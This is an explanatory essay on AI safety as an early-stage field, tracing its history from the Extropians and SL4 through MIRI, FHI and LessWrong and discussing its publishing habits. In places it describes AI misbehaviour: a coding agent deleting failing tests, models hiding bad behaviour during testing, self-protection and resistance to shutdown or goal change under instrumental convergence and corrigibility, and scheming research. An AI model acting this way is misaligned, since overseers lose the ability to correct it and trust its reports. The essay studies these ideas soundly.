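# AI safety as a young research field, and how its growth affects progress

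## What does it mean to call AI safety an early-stage field?

AI safety researchers try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their technical work includes testing what a system can do, looking for ways to make it behave as intended, and building tools to monitor it once people are using it. Their policy work covers laws, standards and the conduct of the companies that build AI. The harms range from chatbots that encourage a vulnerable user's false beliefs, to AI systems that help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, to the loss of human control over highly capable systems.

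Alignment is the part of technical AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. For example, if a user wants a working program and a coding agent deletes the tests the program keeps failing, the agent is misaligned in a small way. Safety is broader than alignment, because someone can misuse even a perfectly aligned system. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on safety. Alignment and capability research overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product.

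Capability research and alignment research differ most clearly in the evidence they need. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that capability researchers show what a system can do, usually by its average score on a public test, while alignment researchers have to show what a system will not do even when somebody tries to make it. A success rate of 99.9% is excellent in most of AI, but for a safety claim the 0.1% of cases that failed matter most. An advanced model might also hide bad behaviour during testing. Alignment researchers therefore find it harder to prove that they have made progress, and outsiders find it harder to judge how fast the work is advancing.

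### Four meanings of "early-stage"

People who want more researchers in AI safety often call the field young or early-stage, and conclude that a capable newcomer could contribute a lot. These terms can mean that few people work in the field, that its history is short, that its researchers have not agreed on problems or methods, or that many easy results remain to be found. Only the last of these directly implies that a newcomer could contribute a lot.

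Far fewer people work on AI safety than on making AI more capable. The field's age depends on where one starts counting. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the worry that machines might take control back to Alan Turing in 1951, its modern development to the early 2000s, and the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016. Many specialists in neighbouring areas still don't know the field's vocabulary. In the survey of 111 AI experts reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence (the idea that very different goals would all give a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off) and with scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check). The sample is small and two thirds academic, but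 it suggests that even accomplished AI researchers may be beginners when they enter safety research.

The existence of easy results is the hardest of the four to establish, because nobody can count discoveries that haven't been made. People tend to infer it from the small number of researchers, reasoning that if hardly anyone has looked, easy results must remain. That may be right, but a field can also stay small because researchers can find few workable approaches to its problem.

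A field can be small without being young or lacking agreed methods. Few scholars read Sumerian for a living, yet they have more than a century of work behind them and broadly agree on how to go about it. A field can also be young and have agreed methods, as mechanistic interpretability does. Researchers in this part of AI safety try to work out what the computations inside a neural network are doing. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey dates the subfield to about 2012 but argues that it had shared ideas and methods from the start, because it took them from computational neuroscience. Its researchers look for the inputs that excite an artificial neuron most, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with real neurons in 1959. They also switch off parts of a network to see what changes, as neuroscientists do when they cool or burn a patch of brain. Sharkey grants that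 the subfield looks less settled if it is counted as a branch of machine learning. Agreed methods have not made its problems easy, either. Sharkey complains that the inherited framework is not a very good one, since computational neuroscience has itself made limited progress.

### Kuhn's account, and the "pre-paradigmatic" label

Many alignment researchers describe their field as pre-paradigmatic. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science whose 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* set out a theory of how sciences develop. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Thomas Kuhn* describes the stages of development in his theory.

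An immature science has competing schools. They differ in their procedures, their theories and even their view of what the world is made of, and they spend much of their energy arguing with one another over fundamentals. Progress is difficult even within a single school. Then one school solves some of their shared problems so impressively that researchers leave the other schools to join it. Its solution becomes a paradigm in Kuhn's narrower sense, a model of good work. Researchers draw on it for new puzzles, ways to attack them, and a standard for judging answers. Kuhn's examples include Antoine Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry and Isaac Newton's *Principia*. In a wider sense, "paradigm" also covers everything the community now shares, including its theories, instruments and values.

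Next comes "normal science", which Kuhn compared to doing crosswords or jigsaws. Researchers know roughly what a solution would look like and have a fair chance of finding one, so solutions accumulate. They ignore or explain away anomalies, the results that don't fit, for as long as they can. If enough troublesome anomalies build up, they lose confidence in the framework and a crisis begins. A revolution follows if they replace the framework with a rival, which sometimes means losing explanations the old one provided.

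Kuhn's account complicates the argument that a field should recruit more researchers because it is at an early stage. Under a paradigm, a new researcher can take up a puzzle with a known method for attacking it and a standard for judging the answer. New researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field instead join a school and its dispute with other schools. Lack of agreement is therefore a reason to expect less from additional researchers, unless one of them makes the breakthrough that settles the dispute. People disagree about whether having more researchers makes such a breakthrough more likely.

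Alignment researchers mean something fairly modest when they call the field early-stage. The research group Dovetail explains in *Pre-paradigmatic* that the field has no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress, though people do agree on a rough cluster of problems that need a paradigm.

There is good evidence for that description. Jha and colleagues find that the technical literature uses "alignment" for at least three different ideals. Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does the tasks people give it. Others ask whether it creates or worsens bad trends in society, such as the spread of misinformation. A third group asks whether a future system, far more capable than today's, would steer the world towards outcomes people do not want and resist their control. These ideals can conflict. If somebody found a way to stop language models from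 confidently stating falsehoods, researchers worried about misinformation would welcome it, but some of those worried about an AI takeover might object that it makes models more competent without making their aims safer. The field therefore lacks a common standard of the kind Kuhn had in mind, since researchers can disagree about whether a result is progress or a step backwards.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as AI safety. The simple definition in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI, and many safety researchers would probably accept it. In practice, however, the community often treats some research that fits this definition as marginal or as part of another field. Anyone counting safety researchers first has to decide whether to include the people who do that research.

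Independent checking is also weak in AI safety. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. With only ten papers and one coder, the true share of independently checked work could be as high as about 28%, which would still make it uncommon.

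Even so, there is a fair amount of agreement about what needs doing. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including academics, government scientists and staff of leading AI companies, contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It covers only technical work, and groups the priorities under assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse. This agreement is an achievement for a field with so many factions, but it is weaker than a paradigm, since people can put the same item on a list and disagree about what would count as having dealt with it. The document's glossary includes a note that different authors use non-equivalent definitions of its terms, including alignment.

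Some researchers doubt that alignment must ever settle into one paradigm, or that it should try. Kuhn drew his examples from sciences that explain existing phenomena, such as motion or combustion, whereas alignment researchers want to make something work. They may need one framework for the kinds of AI people will build and another for what good behaviour is, and fixing either too early could lock in a mistake that takes decades to undo. One school may also never win over the others, because researchers concerned with systems more capable than any human cannot test their methods on such systems before they exist, and they disagree about how much they can learn from today's models. Jha and colleagues would give the different ideals separate conferences and pools of reviewers. Others would be content if the field learned to form a paradigm, notice when it was failing and form another. If these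 doubters are right, "pre-paradigmatic" is misleading, because it implies that a possibly lasting condition is only a stage.

### What supporters of growth claim

In 2022, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as they can, made the case for growth. Some alignment researchers were very pessimistic at the time, and the post gave two reasons not to be sure of failure. One was that research is hard to predict. Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away and helped build the first aeroplane two years later, so a field can feel stuck until just before a breakthrough.

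The other reason was that hardly anyone had worked on the problem. The post estimated that about 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from perhaps five a decade earlier. It pointed out that most important discoveries in other sciences took thousands of scientists decades of work. Slow progress was therefore to be expected, and the problem would probably need tens of thousands of people working over several decades.

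This is a reasonable answer to despair, but a weaker argument that more researchers are the remedy, because 150 people would also have made little progress on an intractable problem. The post argued for a large workforce because it ranked alignment among the hardest intellectual problems of the age, so its case does not depend on easy results. Its figures date from 2022. The field has grown since, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that AI developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their safety and oversight work, so a count of people no longer captures all the labour.

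People who argue this way tend to conflate three claims. The first is that one additional researcher adds a lot (in economists' terms, the marginal return is high). The second is that a larger field makes faster progress. The third, and most ambitious, is that a larger field will find a solution before the arrival of AI systems that would be dangerous without one.

The estimate from 2022 can show how far apart these are. Take ten thousand people for thirty years as a low reading of it, which makes 300,000 researcher-years. The 150 people of 2022 would have needed 2,000 years to put in that much work. One more colleague would have brought the finish forward by about thirteen years, an astonishing return on a single career. Doubling the field would have saved a thousand years. Neither would have produced a solution within the lifetime of anyone involved, and to finish in ten years the field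 would have needed 30,000 people at once. (The sum supposes that every researcher-year counts the same and that people can divide the work freely. Critics of growth dispute both.)

The claims don't imply each other in the other direction either. In a very large field, one more person may make no visible difference while five thousand more still speed up progress. And a small group might solve the problem in time without growing.

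There may also be no solution of the kind people hope for. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across all the open-ended conditions in which people use AI, though it allows that particular alignment problems may be solvable. On that view, more researchers could keep reducing the danger for as long as people build new systems, and it would make little sense to ask when they will finish.

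Time matters to the most ambitious claim because capability research continues in the meantime. Late in 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that the best AI models won more than nine in ten runs of the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* at its basic difficulty. Six months earlier, the best models could hardly win it. A researcher who began a three-year doctorate in alignment at the start of those six months would still have had two and a half years to go. A game is a narrow test, however. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard the group sets for an employee. Nobody knows how long that shortfall will last, so the ten years in the calculation above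 could be far too long or far too short.

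## How did small communities shape early AI safety thinking?

If the 2022 estimate quoted earlier is right, perhaps five people worked full-time on technical AI safety around 2012. The field grew out of a few mailing lists, blogs and small institutes whose members often knew one another. In a group that small, one friendship or donation can change what everybody works on, and it is hard to know what would have happened without it. Several people outside the group reached the same ideas on their own, which is the best available evidence on that question.

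### Warnings without a field

A few eminent scientists warned about the risks of AI decades before anybody worked on the problem. Turing did so in 1951, and in 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote about the moral and technical consequences of automation. *Timeline of AI safety* quotes the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who credited Wiener with clearly stating the central difficulty, that people may be unable to predict or reverse what a machine does once it is more intelligent than those who set its objectives. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces the idea of an "intelligence explosion" to the statistician I. J. Good. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could also design better machines, which would soon leave human intelligence far behind.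 He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

In 1970 Good went further and proposed an association to study the implications of such machines. Although he was a well-known scientist, no field formed around the idea for thirty years, and the earliest AI safety organisation listed in *Timeline of AI safety* dates from 2000. The delay may have been reasonable, since the computers of 1970 gave people little to test or fear.

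### The Extropians and SL4

People at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory also talked about the dangers of AI, but nobody recorded those conversations. The first archived discussion was among the Extropians, who were libertarian transhumanists (people who want to use technology to extend human life and abilities). According to *The Subculture*, they grew from a few dozen to a couple of hundred people around 1990 and had their own handshake. Their email list dates from 1991. Max More, who co-founded their institute, confirmed in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation* (More, 2001) that a member named Perry had started it.

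The Extropians mailing list could be very quiet. *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)* (Wilson, 1994) shows 24 messages from 21 people in about a week, though Wilson forwarded the figures while joking about how subdued the list had become after one member left. The list mattered because of its members. *a double feature on the extropians* names the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the cryptography enthusiast Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then a teenager and never went to university.

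One exchange shows how discussion on the list led to longer work. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on an essay by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who had popularised Good's idea of an intelligence explosion under the name "the Singularity". Thirteen replied, including More. Yudkowsky thought More's reply underestimated how different an AI would be from humans, and began a long document on how to design one, "Coding a Transhuman AI".

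At this point Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity to come sooner. His charter for a new mailing list, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), gave the members' shared interest as bringing it about "as fast as possible". The list was for practical projects, because people had complained that the Extropians never discussed what to do now and had no resources to do it with. It excluded philosophy, ethics and morality as topics. Yudkowsky also remarked that the movement had too many brains for its money, and proposed relaxing the entry standards for millionaires.

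According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky changed his mind between 2000 and 2003, coming to believe that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily follow human morality. Much of the argument over that question took place on another mailing list, SL4, whose first message is dated 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling a future technology is.

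Most of the evidence for how the argument went comes from memory. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by someone who moved from the Extropians to SL4, recalls a long dispute over whether highly capable AI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky held that it would be dangerous, and the memoirist was eventually persuaded. The memoirist admits to being hazy about dates and is the only source for how much the dispute dominated the list. But the surviving messages show people working through design questions. *Re: supergoal stability*, a message from May 2002, objects to treating a Friendly AI as a complex dynamical system whose goals might drift. It argues that the designers would need to understand the intelligence they were building and could not rely on a description of its surface behaviour.

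The SL4 mailing list's archive contains more than 21,000 messages, but the group remained closely connected to its parent group. The Extropy Institute lent the server for the list's first live chat, which Yudkowsky (2002) announced in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*. SL4 noted on its website that there was considerable overlap between the two groups' chat room users.

Even without the mailing lists, others would almost certainly have warned about the risks of AI in the early 2000s, because others did. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published a widely read warning about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. In 2004 the legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risks of general AI at some length in a book on catastrophes, and the institute that Yudkowsky founded later judged that Posner had apparently worked them out independently. Neither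 Joy nor Posner built a research group around the subject. Academics held a symposium on "machine ethics" in 2005, and their field might have taken up the subject, but they mostly studied how to make ordinary machines behave ethically and had little contact with the people worried about superintelligence. It is much less clear that anybody would have been working on the problem full-time without the mailing lists.

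### The Singularity Institute

At a gathering in May 2000, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel talked with Yudkowsky about starting an organisation. On 27 July, the three founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its official purpose until 2007 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so its founders meant to build the AI as well as make it safe.

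Yudkowsky published version 1.0 of "Creating Friendly AI" in June 2001. As Burden describes it, a Friendly AI would be benevolent and on the whole act to people's benefit. Its main goal would be to become more friendly, and it would treat its current idea of friendliness as a hypothesis to correct through experience. The document's contents pages show an engineer's concern with how this could fail, with sections on layered mistake detection and on "subgoal stomp", a failure in which a subgoal overrides the goal it was supposed to serve. The document cited hardly any earlier work in AI, philosophy or psychology and invented terms for things that already had names, which can't have helped it reach academics. It also addressed problems that the machine ethics literature had mostly not covered, such as an AI that rewrites itself.

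For years the institute did little beyond supporting Yudkowsky's own research. In 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that same year it cancelled a programming language it had been developing for AI. Tyler Emerson joined as director in 2004. In the winter of 2005–06 the investor Peter Thiel agreed to match donations up to $100,000. Between 2005 and 2007 Marcello Herreshoff, Nick Hay and Peter de Blanc worked with Yudkowsky at various times on technical problems. They published almost none of this work, partly because they feared that publishing it would help others build general AI before anyone knew how to make it safe.

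An organisation with three founders and one main researcher depends almost entirely on those few people. If Atkins and Stoeckel had skipped that gathering, it is not obvious who else would have paid somebody to think about AI safety in 2001.

### Oxford, and two blogs

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford owed its start to luck. James Martin, an entrepreneur turned futurist, gave the university more than £70 million in 2005, and Bostrom, by then a researcher there, persuaded Oxford to spend a small part of it on questions about humanity's long-term prospects. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough repeats a story that Oxford happened to seat Bostrom next to Martin at a donors' dinner. Ough calls this institute lore and says the details are now hazy, so the gift is the more reliable part of the account.

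At first FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, including Anders Sandberg, a fellow Extropian. Bostrom told Ough that the job called for people who could work in "areas where there is not yet a very clear methodology", a description that largely fits a pre-paradigmatic field. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an avowedly partial history, puts the funding from Martin's Oxford school at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. The money came with pressure to publish papers that other academics would recognise. Much of the early work was therefore on the ethics of human enhancement, which the European Union was funding, and AI was not yet a core part of the research. Still, FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks brought Yudkowsky, one of the speakers, together with academics who studied very different dangers. Being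 part of Oxford helped FHI bring these people together in a way that SL4 could not.

FHI was also involved in Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning that began in November 2006 with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main writers. Yudkowsky's reason for writing about reasoning went back to SL4. LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong* recounts that Yudkowsky grew exasperated with how people argued on the list, tried and failed to teach them probability theory, and withdrew to do the research directly. When that also went too slowly, Yudkowsky decided to teach the reasoning skills that a future AI safety researcher would need. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* supports this with a first-hand account of being so bad at a piece of probabilistic reasoning that Yudkowsky wrote a guide to it.

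Yudkowsky wrote about rationality almost daily for nearly three years to recruit people to AI safety. In March 2009 the posts became the first material for LessWrong, a site where anybody could contribute. He and Hanson also used the blogs to debate at length whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that a single project would get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected more gradual change. James Miller and Carl Shulman contributed guest posts to the debate.

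Shulman's path shows how people moved between these groups. In 2005 Shulman was the "gatekeeper" in one of Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments, a conversation in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded Shulman to let it out. The guest posts followed, and in 2016 Shulman co-wrote a paper with Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong of FHI on how a race between AI projects could push them to cut corners on safety.

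Wei Dai posted to the Extropians from 1997, to SL4 from 2002 and to LessWrong from 2009, according to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. *Timeline of the rationality community* records that Dai also started a mailing list in January 1998 to discuss the theory that all possible worlds exist. In 2009 Yudkowsky began writing on LessWrong about decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, because a Friendly AI would need a sound decision theory. The discussions led to a workshop and then to a separate mailing list.

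A standard puzzle illustrates their goal. You are stranded in a desert, and a driver who is excellent at reading people will take you to town only if you are going to pay on arrival. Once in town, you have nothing to gain by paying. An agent that always does what is best from the present moment on would refuse to pay, so the driver leaves it to die. Under Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the rule that would have served it best across all the situations it might have faced, and then follows it. This agent would pay once in town, so the driver takes it there.

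Yudkowsky's paper "Timeless Decision Theory" (2010) mostly set out results he had reached before the discussions. The group's contribution is clearer in the many variants of updateless theory that its members developed afterwards. This is about the best example of a small online community making technical progress that its members might not have made separately. Researchers still disagree about whether this progress bears on the safety of the AI systems that people later built.

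### The path of one idea

Instrumental convergence, introduced in the previous section, is easier to trace than most ideas in the field because nearly all of these groups discussed it. The basic idea is older than any of them. In Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, a computer program learns to protect itself and acquire resources, and fakes its own death to gather power in secret.

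In "Creating Friendly AI", Yudkowsky treated this kind of plot as a design problem. The document discusses "convergent subgoals", an earlier name for the idea, among the behaviours that generally emerge in goal systems. An AI could therefore seek more computers without being malicious or even unusual.

In a 2003 paper, Bostrom gave the memorable example of an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who tries to interfere, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. It is uncertain who first thought of the example. Yudkowsky said in 2018 that he had, "as far as I know", but his recollection is the only evidence. The public archives of the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists contain no mention of the paperclips before Bostrom's paper. They first come up on SL4 in June 2004, when people already treated the example as familiar.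 Bostrom was certainly reading Yudkowsky at the time, because the 2003 paper cites Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made the general argument in "The Basic AI Drives" in 2008. Suppose a system predicts the results of its actions and picks whatever best serves its goal. It has a reason to protect itself, because it can't work towards the goal if it is destroyed. It also has a reason to resist being given a different goal, because its present goal would then be less likely to be achieved. More resources would help with almost any goal. Omohundro also expected such systems to improve themselves and to make their decisions more rational. The argument doesn't depend on any particular goal, which makes it much stronger than a story about paperclips. It does assume a system that consistently pursues some goal, and Burden notes that people, who are generally intelligent,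 do not obviously behave like that.

In 2012 Bostrom recast these drives as the instrumental convergence thesis in the journal *Minds and Machines*. The word "drive" suggests an urge inside the machine, but Bostrom was only claiming that agents would probably behave this way. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. It is a reply to people who expect a sufficiently clever machine to see that turning everyone into paperclips is wrong. Sandberg counts both theses among the discussions in the young AI safety community that FHI formalized.

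The idea became a technical problem in 2015, when Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI, with Armstrong of FHI, presented a paper on "corrigibility" at a workshop of a major AI conference. A corrigible system lets people correct it. The researchers considered an AI with an off switch and asked how much it should value being shut down. It has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch if it values shutdown too little, and a reason to make them press it if it values shutdown too much. Burden, summarising the result, explains that even a system made exactly indifferent, the obvious compromise, may take large risks and force a shutdown whenever things go less than very well. A year later Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of the AI company DeepMind published a paper on "safely interruptible agents", systems that learn by trial and error without learning to avoid interruptions.

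Yudkowsky, Bostrom or one of their colleagues took part in every step after the novel except Omohundro's, and one contemporary reader believed that Yudkowsky's warnings had prompted that one too. But a novelist had the central idea in 1977 without such a community, and the argument takes only a few lines once somebody asks the question. I think others would probably have found it within a decade or so. The groups contributed by working on it until it became a problem that researchers could publish on. Even then it did not spread very far, judging by the 2025 survey of AI experts described earlier.

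### Opening to machine learning

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) grew out of a book on existential risks (risks of human extinction or of something comparably bad) that he started in 2009, in which the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. As the chapter grew, FHI also turned towards AI. In January 2011 it held its first conference on AI, where an early manuscript of the book circulated and Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk. It hired Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety in 2011 and 2012.

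Bostrom's book was a bestseller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and Sam Altman, who helped found OpenAI the next year, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. It also came out at a good time. Since 2012, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, had been producing results that surprised even specialists, so readers could connect Bostrom's abstract argument with something in the news. Burden credits both the book and deep learning with attracting researchers and money. Because they arrived together, there is no good way to measure their separate effects.

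In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, brought AI researchers and people worried about AI risk together in Puerto Rico. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists MIRI as a co-organiser, whereas Sandberg names only the Future of Life Institute. The Future of Life Institute then ran its first round of grants, from which FHI's researchers received $1.8 million, roughly what Martin's school had given FHI in its first six or seven years. Ough describes a donation by Musk as the first major funding for AI safety work. Funding had clearly grown, but whether Musk's donation came first depends on what counts as major, because Thiel had been supporting the Singularity Institute since 2006.

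In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research agenda that machine learning researchers could use. It described five problems using examples such as a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, cover up a mess so that it no longer sees any, try something dangerous while learning, or behave badly in a building unlike those it trained in. The fifth problem is that its owners cannot check everything it does. Studying these problems did not require a belief in superintelligence, and a doctoral student could run an experiment on any of them. The off-switch paper of the year before, by contrast, was about an idealised agent that nobody could build.

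Russell, who had given the keynote at an FHI conference in 2013, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, made AI safety a focus area that year. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, had written a critique of the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) in 2012, but Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. It also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, eight times what it gave MIRI that year. FHI received £1.6 million and started an AI governance programme under Dafoe.

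Researchers moved in the same direction as the money. Jan Leike spent time at FHI and then helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Developers of large language models came to rely on this method. FHI's staff had begun to publish at AI conferences, partly because practitioners doubted that AI safety involved any real science. According to a later version of *History of Less Wrong*, activity on LessWrong had peaked between 2011 and 2013. It was at its lowest in 2016 and 2017, just as the field was becoming established in companies and universities.

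Of these turns, this one looks the least dependent on particular people. Engineers who train systems with rewards would have run into systems that earned the reward in unintended ways, and wanted to fix the problem, even if no one had written about paperclip maximizers. Concern about losing control of far more capable systems depended more on particular people, because no product was failing in that way in 2016. Most of those who brought that concern into machine learning had encountered it through Bostrom's book, FHI's conferences or LessWrong. Without those sources, the companies would probably still have had safety teams by 2017, but fewer people on those teams would have been thinking about machines more intelligent than humans.

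## Which habits and gaps did the founding groups leave?

By 2017 AI safety had a place in companies and universities, but many of its researchers kept habits that began on the mailing lists and blogs. This resembles what biologists call a founder effect, in which the descendants of a small founding population continue to share its unusual traits. The first members of a research field choose its terms and meeting places and recruit many of the next members, so they affect how much each later recruit can contribute. A newcomer who can find earlier work and get good criticism can build on that work instead of risking a year spent repeating it.

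### What later researchers gained

The founders were willing to work on a problem that universities ignored. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Ambitious young academics had good reason to stay away, so people who cared less about academic approval had to start the field.

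The founders also left a vocabulary. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sorts 1,780 safety papers by the risks they address. Its categories include instrumental goals and recursive self-improvement, which people had argued about on SL4 and the early blogs. Shared terms save a lot of explaining, but only among people who know them.

Online discussion was fast and open to anyone who could follow it. The LessWrong post *You should go to ML conferences* estimates that mainstream machine learning researchers reach conceptual ideas one to five years after people on the forums do. The post calls this a vague impression, and the estimate comes from inside the community, but even a one-year lead would be useful in a field that moves this quickly.

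The forums also gave readers a way to become researchers, as Yudkowsky had intended. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a typical path in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. A computer science student joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online debates, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers in the evenings. Formal programmes now also help people become researchers. According to Transformer, applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Ahmed and colleagues are wary of the path they describe because people who follow it pick up the community's moral convictions along with its claims about AI.

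### Forums or peer review

Many researchers still publish mainly on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. In *Publish or perish* (2023), Krueger says he asked some of them why they didn't submit their work to machine learning conferences. They first said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, then that they didn't know how to write such papers, and finally that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. Krueger concluded that funders should pay only for work that outsiders can read. He also suspected, "cynically", that avoiding conferences protects researchers from more skilled people who might make their work obsolete.

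The post started a long argument. One commenter, who had worked full-time on alignment for two years, answered that writing for conferences would halve some people's research output, and that the loss could be greater because they would also choose different projects. This commenter had reached more neuroscientists by contacting them directly than papers would have. Others replied that few people are so energetic, and that much forum work would not pass peer review because it repeats work the writer has never heard of. Another commenter responded to the accusation of avoiding competition by pointing out that anyone can read a forum post, whereas many journals charge for access.

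The best argument for publishing in that exchange is that a researcher does all the work of writing a paper, while most of the benefit goes to others. Researchers will therefore write too few papers even if each of them correctly judges how much work a paper takes.

Defenders of the forums told Transformer that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect human-level AI within two years feel they don't have time to write. Reviewing in computer science is also often poor. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them have ChatGPT do the job that a major conference has formally condemned the practice.

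These complaints are fair, and the founders are not solely responsible for the habit, since machine learning researchers in general now post papers online before review. But researchers who don't want to wait for a slow review can post a paper online and still submit it. Writing it up takes effort, but the outside criticism may be worth it. *The role of academia in AI safety* argues that preparing papers forces researchers to make vague problems concrete, and that universities offer mentoring that independent researchers lack.

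Transformer gives an example of what can go wrong without such criticism. Some researchers compare the study of "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue aims of their own, with research on ape language from about fifty years ago. They warn that a close-knit group that already expects rogue behaviour may read too much into ambiguous results. They want stronger evidence because they take the risk seriously.

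### Work the community overlooked

"Creating Friendly AI" cited hardly any earlier research, and some academics think the habit persists. Natural language processing researchers complain in *Transformer* that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" existing methods. Mainstream researchers also almost never cite AI safety forums when they rediscover ideas from them, according to "You should go to ML conferences". The post's guess is that conferences have two to three times as much relevant work on current kinds of AI as the safety community's channels.

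Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, systematically reviewed academic research on AI safety. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, from design to removal. The search found 2,666 papers, and following the references of 11 influential papers added another 117. They kept 383 after dropping papers that were not mainly about AI, did not cite the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow domain.

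Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group covers noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails because its training images are mislabelled. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", contains the founders' favourite subjects, including corrigibility, AI systems that modify themselves, and containing a superintelligence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than preventing extinction and continues the safety engineering of fields such as aviation. They worry that equating the field with preventing extinction excludes researchers who do not share that view. In Tech Policy Press' *From doomsday to due diligence*, Kasirzadeh adds that this view can also make practical lawmakers wary of what sounds like science fiction.

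The method accounts for part of this result. The word "robust" brings in many ordinary machine learning papers, and the indexes leave out the forums, where people discuss existential risk most, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. Their review is good evidence that many people work on AI safety in the broad sense that *What Is AI Safety?* defends, preventing harm, but weak evidence about how many work on the founders' problem of keeping people in control of a system more capable than they are. A classifier that tolerates bad labels may do little to solve that problem.

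Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, had tried to put a number on that contribution in 2020. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* starts from an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. It then calculates the share of their work that bears on controlling highly advanced AI:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, and CS is the part of that work that also helps make present systems safe. S is the share that goes directly into the safety of present systems. SL is the part of present-day safety work that also helps with far more advanced systems.

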